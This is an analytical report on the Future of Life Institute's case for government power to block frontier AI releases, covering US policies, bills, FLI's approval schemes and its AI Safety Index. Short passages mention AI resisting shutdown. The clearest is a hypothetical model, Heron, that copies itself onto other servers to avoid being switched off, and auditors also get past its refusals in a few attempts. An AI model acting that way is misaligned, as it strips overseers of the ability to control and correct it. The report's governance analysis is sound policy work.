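# The Future of Life Institute's case for government power to block frontier AI releases

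## What it means for a government to be able to block an AI model

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2014 with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and several colleagues. Tegmark was president for years, but FLI's 2026 statements list Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, and none of the leading laboratories did.

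FLI now wants governments to have a standing legal power to delay or forbid the deployment of a frontier model before it happens (pre-deployment authority). A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Deployment means putting a model into use, whether by customers or the public (external deployment, or a release) or by the developer's own staff (internal deployment). Most US proposals concern releases.

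A government can have a good deal of influence over a release without being able to stop it. The table lists five degrees of power, from weakest to strongest, with American examples. Of these, only the executive order and the California law are in effect.

| Degree of power | What the government can do | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Examine a model if the developer offers it | Executive order of June 2, 2026 |
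| Compulsory disclosure | Make the developer publish its safety practices | California's SB 53 |
| Compulsory testing or audit | Make the developer undergo an examination, without a veto over the release | Great American AI Act draft; OpenAI's proposed federal framework |
| Conditional release | Forbid a release until the developer meets legal conditions | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
| Prohibition | Forbid a class of system outright | Sanders–Casar bill |

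### Voluntary review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Donald Trump signed on June 2, governs federal review. The review covers only a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Agencies had 60 days to devise classified benchmarks for that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The review does not cover help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

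A participating developer first asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for the public release that follows. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI models* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) describes the 30 days as running up to public release, but under the order they end at the handover to partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The administration shortened the period after AI companies objected, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026).

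A company that declines faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, which would forbid an activity until a public authority approves it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless warned clients that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Some pressure followed within weeks. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported on June 24 that the White House had publicly urged Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models.

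*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...* (Center for American Progress, 2026) goes further and calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Its main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. A broad launch of GPT-5.6 had to wait until the administration approved it in July. This sequence lends some support to the claim that OpenAI complied out of fear, but the claim is the think tank's inference. OpenAI spoke only of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. The Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic under export law, which the June order neither created nor extended.

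Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the detailed rules are secret. The administration finished them in early August and planned to show them only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They were still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) listed questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the rules cover.

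The administration still says it prefers cooperation. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

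Under a second voluntary arrangement, developers agree to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that developers can walk away at any time.

### Compulsory disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document setting out the risks they test for and what they will do at each danger threshold. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

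A company also violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published framework, which gives some legal force to an otherwise voluntary commitment. But the company still decides what the framework says. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with the law even though its framework describes its precautions only in cursory terms. Bullock sees no realistic way to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide. California also cannot block a release because a framework is weak. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Illinois law adds audits.

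### Compulsory testing without a veto

Two federal proposals from June 2026 would put outsiders inside the process and still leave the decision to release with the developer.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies on third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a developer. Bullock explains that CAISI would become a regulator with $100 million a year in authorized funding. It would license the auditors, set minimum standards for their work and write rules on conflicts of interest. Licensing matters because developers pay their auditors. Bullock expects that under the Illinois law, which has no licensing, auditors will compete to give their customers the least trouble.

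Auditors under the federal draft would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, and whether it follows its own framework. CAISI could penalize a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records. It is much less clear what would happen after a bad audit, and a developer that let the auditors in but ignored their advice might face no consequence. Bullock wants Congress to add an explicit enforcement power to the draft. He considers it the best federal framework proposed so far, but opposes passing it as written, mainly because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. In July 2026 it was still a discussion draft that its sponsors had circulated for comment but not formally introduced.

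The other proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), advises Congress and is dated the same day as Trump's order. OpenAI wants the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Government testers would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. CAISI could then recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

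OpenAI adds a deadline. If CAISI fails to finish within a period fixed by law, for example because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Without this clause, a slow agency could hold up a product indefinitely without ever finding anything wrong with it. But the clause also makes the strength of the requirement depend on the agency's capacity. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that the evaluation would carry real force only if CAISI had enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. CAISI had between 20 and 30 full-time employees in June, according to the German Marshall Fund, and has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way. OpenAI partly anticipates the problem by proposing that the duty start only once CAISI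 has the expertise and capacity to do the work. That could take years, and Khan notes that some of the necessary tests do not exist yet. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure how much AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Even without a veto, an evaluation of this kind would put some pressure on developers. A developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would do so publicly. OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies bar unevaluated frontier systems from government computers, so a company that skipped evaluation would lose a large customer.

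### Conditional release

A government has full pre-deployment authority when the law forbids a release until the developer has met certain conditions. In the fall of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The trade publication Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its terms. The bill would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary commercial AI. The Department of Energy would test these models for dangers such as weaponization, scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Until a developer complied, it could not deploy the model in interstate or foreign commerce,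 including by publishing it for anyone to download. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

Under the bill, which Congress has not passed, a developer that wants to release a model would have to take part in the program and supply what the department asks for, but the model would not have to pass the tests. If it did badly, the developer would receive a formal report, but the bill as introduced would not make the release illegal on that basis alone. The power to refuse a dangerous model would have to come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

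Other proposals do make release depend on the result of testing or review. Third Way argues that a model that fails its review should not be released to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the developers such a law would bind, published its own framework. According to Khan's summary, it would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

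FLI's central demand belongs with these stronger versions. FLI wants approval to depend on evidence of safety, with the burden of proof on the developer. If tests were inconclusive, a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but would have to wait under FLI's rule.

The European Union's arrangement falls between compulsory testing and conditional release. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Through the Commission, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but providers do not need its approval to release one.

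### Prohibition

Under conditional release, a developer could in principle satisfy the regulator. A prohibition removes that possibility for a whole class of systems. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill of this kind in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, describes a ban on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", which would cover training and internal use as well as release. A company that tried to evade the ban could be dissolved (the sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty"), and an individual who did so could face up to 20 years in prison.

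Much depends on the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models equal skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work, so a court might decide that this second part covers products now on sale.

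The sponsors propose a pause on advanced AI short of superintelligence, followed by something closer to conditional release. Development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

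FLI similarly favors requiring approval for frontier models as a rule and prohibiting the most dangerous systems. Neither the Sanders–Casar bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has become law. Each will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

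## The approval system the institute proposes

FLI has proposed at least eight versions of its approval system since April 2023. In nearly all of them, a developer must satisfy someone outside the company before releasing a powerful model. The versions differ on who decides, which models the rule covers and how much the developer has to prove.

### Certification by auditors

FLI published the first version of its proposal in *Policymaking in the Pause* on April 12, 2023, three weeks after its open letter. The paper listed measures for governments to take whether or not the laboratories agreed to pause. The first would bar any high-risk AI system from use until an accredited third-party auditor had certified it.

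FLI defined these systems broadly. The rule would cover general-purpose models, models that take large amounts of computing power to train, and any system intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Fitting one of these descriptions would be enough, so a bank's credit-scoring program would probably need a certificate, as GPT-4 would.

To get approval, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures to reduce risk, disclose the remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and have procedures for limiting any resulting harm. FLI did not specify who would decide what was tolerable. It based the scheme on the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act, and contrasted it with the voluntary US framework of the time, which let a company accept a risk on society's behalf.

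FLI also recommended that, before training begins, governments make access to large amounts of specialized computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, with a detailed plan for minimizing harm. FLI chose computing power because governments can measure it fairly easily and the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralized. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. The developer would have to complete the assessment, but FLI did not ask that a regulator approve it.

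FLI took its design for the national agency from a 2021 blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. Korinek's agency would decide which systems were advanced enough to oversee, order assessments of their effects, audit companies and publish the general lessons it learned. It would also have enforcement powers to act on the risks it found. Such an agency could perhaps intervene against a dangerous model, but the auditor, not the agency, would decide whether a developer could release one.

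FLI also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. It still pursues this idea at state level through model bills it published in July 2026. In a summary of one of them, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory and they have no access to it. FLI's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would take a different legal route, treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful, but it does not give the government power to block a release.

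### Approval on the model of the drug regulator

Seven weeks after the brief, FLI proposed that the government make the decision instead. It was responding to a one-sentence statement, endorsed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps*, published on May 30, 2023, modeled the proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

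A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to persuade the FDA first. The company pays for the trials and submits the results, and the agency's staff judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the company may not sell the drug. FLI wanted the same default for any AI system above a capability threshold, which it left undefined. Its system had three stages:

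- Before a large training run, an audit would examine the developer's safety and security precautions. FLI took this stage from biosafety rules, under which laboratories need containment measures before they handle dangerous organisms.
- Before deployment, the developer would apply for approval. It would have to provide enough evidence that the system posed no "undue risk" to individuals, communities or society, and that the expected benefits outweighed the risks and harmful side effects.
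- After approval, monitoring would continue for as long as the system was in use, much as drug companies and the FDA keep track of side effects.

This standard was much harder to meet than the one in April because it required a net benefit. A developer with good safeguards might have earned an auditor's certificate by disclosing what could still go wrong. Under the FDA model, it would also have to show that the public would be better off with the system than without it. FLI added that nobody should make the most powerful systems available for public download unless those systems met particularly rigorous requirements.

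Tegmark (2023) presented this design to a Senate forum on October 24, 2023, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*. He called for independent audits and a license before deployment, and for a central federal authority to regulate general-purpose systems. The license would cover highly capable general-purpose AI and narrower systems for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. A system "should not be deployed" if its developer could not prove it suitable.

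Tegmark also wanted auditors to assess what might happen if a developer published a model's weights. Nobody can recall published copies, so he proposed making limits on publication a condition of the license.

Developers could not get a license for "uncontrollable" AI, or superintelligence, which Tegmark defined as systems that far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and that humans therefore cannot understand or effectively control. A developer could not win an exemption with better evidence about its own model, because the definition assumes that control is impossible. The ban would last at least until it was absolutely certain that sufficient protocols existed to keep such systems in check.

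### Thresholds and tiers

That same month FLI began to sort models into tiers. In a table partly based on Anthropic's classification, the Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed no requirements for a program that only plays chess. A model with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving unreliable instructions for making a biological weapon, would need registration before training and safety audits by national authorities before deployment.

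*Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024), FLI's response to a policy outline by a bipartisan group of senators, proposed a list of numerical thresholds. A model that exceeded any one of them would need an independent audit and a license for distribution. FLI's examples were 10^25 computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, and a set score on a test of capability or risk. FLI wanted several thresholds because any single one might miss dangerous models as technology improved, and because developers could game it.

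These example limits would cover some quite small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters reaches the data limit after about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the computing limit. A good home computer can run a model of that size. Covering such models is hard to reconcile with FLI's aim, stated in the same document, of minimizing the burden on smaller developers.

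The auditors in this version would work for the government or be accredited by it, and they could prohibit a release if they found a "significant unresolved risk" to the public. FLI also wanted the law to forbid release unless the developer demonstrated safety, security and net public benefit. If tests were inconclusive, auditors might have no significant risk to cite, but the second rule would still forbid release because the developer had not shown that the model was safe.

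Aguirre worked out the most detailed scheme in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* distinguishes AI development that governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they should manage. The essay's *Appendixes* assign systems to tiers according to whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. GPT-4 falls in tier 1 because, by Aguirre's definitions, it was strong only in generality. The Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI's later o3 model in tier 2 because it also reasoned at a human level.

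A tier 2 developer would register with a national authority before training. Before deployment, it would need independent audits and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. The national authority in each country where people could use the model would have to approve both, so a worldwide release could require many approvals.

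Systems strong in all three qualities would be in tier 3. Their developers would need approval of a safety and security plan before training began, and the finished system would need an off-switch that nobody could remove. Systems trained with at least 10^27 operations, or running at 10^20 operations per second or more, would be in tier 4 and prohibited pending an international agreement.

Aguirre's scheme does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A tier 3 model that showed promise for curing several diseases would still fail if its risk of major harm exceeded the authorized level. Much would therefore depend on where governments set that level, and Aguirre gives no figure.

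### The demands of 2026

FLI's 2026 statements are shorter and leave more of the mechanism unspecified. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans, calls for "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. Overseers would have the authority to prohibit a system before development as well as before release. The declaration also calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

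*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) names no agency and sets no thresholds, and its signatories endorse only the "spirit" of its principles. This probably helped it attract a wide coalition. The organizations listed on its website include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

The declaration also applies the drug comparison to chatbots, which would be tested for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. FLI's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model state bill, would make part of this law by requiring independent tests of chatbots before deployment if minors could foreseeably use them.

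Aguirre made a narrower demand on June 3, the day after Trump signed the order on voluntary review. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but asked for mandatory review of the most powerful systems and government power to block those that pose "an unacceptable national security risk". His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities experts had missed for decades.

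Read literally, Aguirre's statement describes a weaker power than the one FLI proposed in 2023. A model might do serious social harm without threatening national security, and Aguirre did not say that the developer would have to prove anything. But the statement was a short reaction to a security order, not a full proposal, so it is weak evidence that FLI has given up on the broader standard.

On September 16, FLI and 19 other organizations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum requirements for any federal law. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations, but did not explicitly ask for a license or a veto over releases.

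The table compares the versions that specify most about the decision to release.

| Version | Systems covered | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 brief | General-purpose, high-compute or high-stakes systems | Accredited auditor | Developer shows appropriate precautions and discloses remaining risks |
| May 2023 statement | Systems above a capability threshold | Government regulator | Developer shows no undue risk and a net benefit |
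| June 2024 response | Systems over any one of several limits | Licensing authority, with auditors able to prohibit release | Developer shows safety, security and net public benefit |
| Aguirre's tiers, 2025 | Systems strong in at least two of autonomy, generality and intelligence | National authorities | Developer shows that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level |
| June 2026 statement | "The most powerful" systems | Government | Government may block an unacceptable national security risk |

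### The AI Threat Prevention Act

On December 4, 2026, FLI published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed federal law written by Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security. The proposal rests on FLI's claims that AI systems can enable cyberattacks, could help people build chemical and biological weapons, and consistently evade human control. FLI points out that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. The Act would require independent safety testing before such systems "are used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

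FLI's public summary of the Act is three sentences long and leaves the rest of the mechanism to the bill's text. The biggest open question is what happens to a model that does badly on the tests. A law can require testing without requiring a model to pass, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. FLI's earlier proposals all point toward making release depend on the results, but the summary mentions only the testing and the ban.

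FLI does not identify the testers in the summary. "Independent" excludes the developer, but it could mean a government body such as CAISI or a private auditor. In 2024, FLI was willing to accept either. The summary also gives no threshold for the testing requirement and does not name the official or agency that would make the final decision.

The scope of the ban is just as unclear, because FLI's earlier documents use different criteria. Tegmark would have refused a license to systems that far exceed human ability, while Aguirre's tier 4 depends on computing power. The declaration opposes particular designs, including systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. A model could fall under one ban but not the others. For example, a fairly modest system built to copy itself onto other computers would violate the declaration's rule but use far less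 computing power than Aguirre's limit.

The phrase "used or deployed" may be the most important part of the summary. If "used" includes use by the developer's own staff, a company would have to test a model before deploying it internally, including for its own coding or research. But "used" could also mean only use by customers, which would add little to "deployed." FLI's other positions support the broader reading. The September letter to the Senate called for examining models before both internal and external deployment.

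The summary also does not mention deadlines, appeals or penalties. FLI's May 2023 statement and Tegmark's Senate statement did not set a deadline or provide for an appeal either. Under an FDA-style rule, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas OpenAI's proposal lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. A developer deciding whether it could accept FLI's Act would want to know which of these rules the Act contains and whether a court could overturn a refusal.

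Congress already had similar proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, and Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the closest to what FLI asked for in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

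### One model, from training to monitoring

No single FLI document describes the whole process in detail, but the proposals fit together well enough to show how a hypothetical model would go through it. Suppose a company called Northgate plans to build Heron, a general-purpose model that will carry out long research projects on its own. Northgate expects Heron to perform at expert level, which would put it in Aguirre's tier 3.

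Before training starts, Northgate submits its safety and security plan to the national authority. The reviewers refuse to approve it because anyone with a senior engineer's password could copy Heron's weights. Northgate cannot begin training until it fixes the problem. This is the earliest point at which the government could stop Heron.

The authority could next intervene during training, if the government has adopted the hardware controls that Aguirre describes. Northgate's chips would be licensed to perform only a limited amount of computation at a time and would need a new license to continue. The authority could halt the run by withholding that license, and would have to do so if Heron was about to pass 10^27 operations.

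Northgate finishes training within the limit, and its engineers want to use Heron to write software. They would have to wait if the law covers internal deployment. Meanwhile, independent auditors try to make the model misbehave through ordinary conversation and by examining its internal workings. In 4 of 200 attempts, they get around Heron's refusals to help them grow a dangerous virus, but they cannot tell whether its answers would be of real use to an amateur.

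The outcome depends on which version of FLI's system is in force. Under the April 2023 brief, an auditor might certify Heron if Northgate disclosed the weakness and had a plan to address it. Under the FDA model, the government would refuse approval because Northgate has not shown that the risk is acceptable. Under the power Aguirre requested in June 2026, officials might have to decide that Heron posed an unacceptable risk to national security to block the release, which would be difficult when the auditors are unsure.

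Suppose the FDA model applies. Northgate removes the relevant biology from the training data, retrains Heron and runs a trial in which amateurs learn no more from the model than from a search engine. Northgate also presents evidence that Heron speeds up medical research. The authority approves the release on condition that Northgate does not publish the weights.

Three months later, customers report that Heron has been copying itself onto other servers to avoid being shut down. Under the May 2023 statement, Northgate would have to monitor for problems like this and correct them, but FLI did not say there that the government could order a model offline. Chaudhry has since supported such a power. In a statement released by Congressman Lieu's office in support of a bill requiring an AI kill switch, he called for "the technical means and legal authorities to deactivate systems" that pose serious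 risks. An order to take Heron offline would reach the copies Northgate controls but would be of little use against copies on other people's computers, which is why the condition on the weights is important.

If Heron had already done damage, its victims could sue without proving that Northgate was careless. But in Aguirre's version, a developer could return to the ordinary rules, which require victims to prove fault, if an agency or an accredited auditor had approved a safety case showing that the expected harm was negligible.

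## Why the institute says voluntary commitments fail

FLI wants the decision to release a model to rest with someone outside the company because it doubts that companies' promises will survive competition. Its public statements add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies are racing, and each gains by releasing a stronger model before its rivals do.
2. A company that holds back bears the cost alone.
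3. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.
4. Therefore only a rule that binds all the companies will hold.

The institute's argument applies even to companies acting in good faith. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes Tegmark on December 5, 2025 as saying that companies have an incentive to rush out products "even if they have the best intentions". In the same interview, Tegmark called AI the only US industry making powerful technology that is "less regulated than sandwiches". He said a health inspector must check a sandwich shop's kitchen before its first sale, but a company could release superintelligence without any approval. He had made the same comparison with restaurants three days earlier, in a statement published for FLI in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

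Tegmark was right that no US law required anyone to inspect a frontier model before its release, but he exaggerated when he said that AI was "basically not regulated at all". California had already passed SB 53, and consumer protection law applies to AI companies as it does to others. Most software and household goods also go on sale in the United States without a regulator's approval.

The best support for the second premise comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in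 several countries stopped at the same time. A month later Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Even if all three premises are true, they support a common rule but not necessarily a veto. A law that made every company run the same tests or submit to the same audits would also reduce the advantage of being careless. The case for a veto needs the further premise that an outside authority would judge releases better than the developers do.

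### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI's main evidence about company behavior is its AI Safety Index, which it now publishes twice a year. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, company policies, test results, news reports, and the documents developers publish about new models. FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblowing and the internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

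The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the domains they knew well. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, which meant one reviewer could base a current-harms grade mainly on test results while another gave more weight to lawsuits over suicides. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Governance, with four indicators, therefore counted as much as information sharing, with ten.

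FLI has published four editions, adding companies each time. The first covered six companies, the July 2025 edition seven, and the July 2026 edition nine. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the July 2025 results.

| Edition | Companies | Top grade | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | C (Anthropic) | F (Meta) |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (Anthropic) | F (Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek) |
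| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) | D- (Alibaba Cloud) |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (Anthropic) | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

In July 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The companies did worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and had earned their higher marks mostly through research and support for outside researchers.

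The letter grades can mislead because the scorecard rounds every score down. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December to a C in July, but its score was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. FLI's full report gives that same score a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would keep its C+, and only Mistral would fail. Large gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, are more informative.

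### What the grades can support

FLI campaigns for regulation and publishes the grades it cites in support of it. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that prompted FLI's proposal for an FDA-style regulator. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

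FLI answers that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest and left the scoring to them. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so a company can challenge a particular fact. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or one harsh grader lowered a company's score.

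A few indicators come close to measuring agreement with FLI. Companies get credit for answering FLI's survey, for their engagement on safety legislation, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement FLI organized that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for opposing FLI's policies, and FLI could then use the low grade to argue for those policies. The effect on the totals is probably small. All three indicators belong to the information sharing category, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their highest grade.

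Mistral, the European Union's leading AI company, came last even though the EU regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, a result FLI calls "European dissonance". Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which asks whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer can do little to prevent this once it has published the weights. But open weights do not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework or whistleblower policy.

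FLI stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Mistral's grade therefore reflects a period when nobody could fine the company under those rules, and it is not evidence that regulation fails. The reviewers think such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. A later edition could test this, although one company would still be a very small sample.

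The larger difficulty is that poor grades don't by themselves justify a government veto. The grades are evidence that company practice is weak by the standards of seven experts, but they don't show how well a regulator would judge the same models, because FLI has not graded any regulators.

Some of the findings behind the grades are more useful here, because they concern who checks a model and who decides to release it:

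- At OpenAI, executives can reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisory group, although a board committee can reverse their decision.
- At Meta, the chief AI officer approves releases, and the company's framework does not mention any outside audit.
- xAI's framework does not name anyone who makes the decision.
- Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer payment to their outside testers.
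- OpenAI told FLI that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

People with a financial interest in a release judge whether it is safe, often using evidence that nobody else has checked. This is a good reason to want an outside examiner. The reviewers concluded that the industry needs "external verification" and a minimum standard of practice. But compulsory testing or audits could provide both without giving the government a veto.

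FLI's account of the index is also in slight tension with its argument that voluntary commitments fail. It designed the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was already affecting their internal discussions. He took responses from more than half of the companies as a sign that "they care". If he is right, public criticism can improve voluntary behavior to some extent. The response rate is weak evidence of progress, though, because five of eight companies answered in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

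### The weakened pledges to pause

The third premise, that companies can withdraw their promises, has more direct support. In July 2026 FLI reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding. The 2024 version of its framework kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", regardless of what other companies did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that framework with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams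 and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, call this the framework's most significant update yet.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation FLI worries about most. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced that situation when it gave up its promise to delay in it. The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

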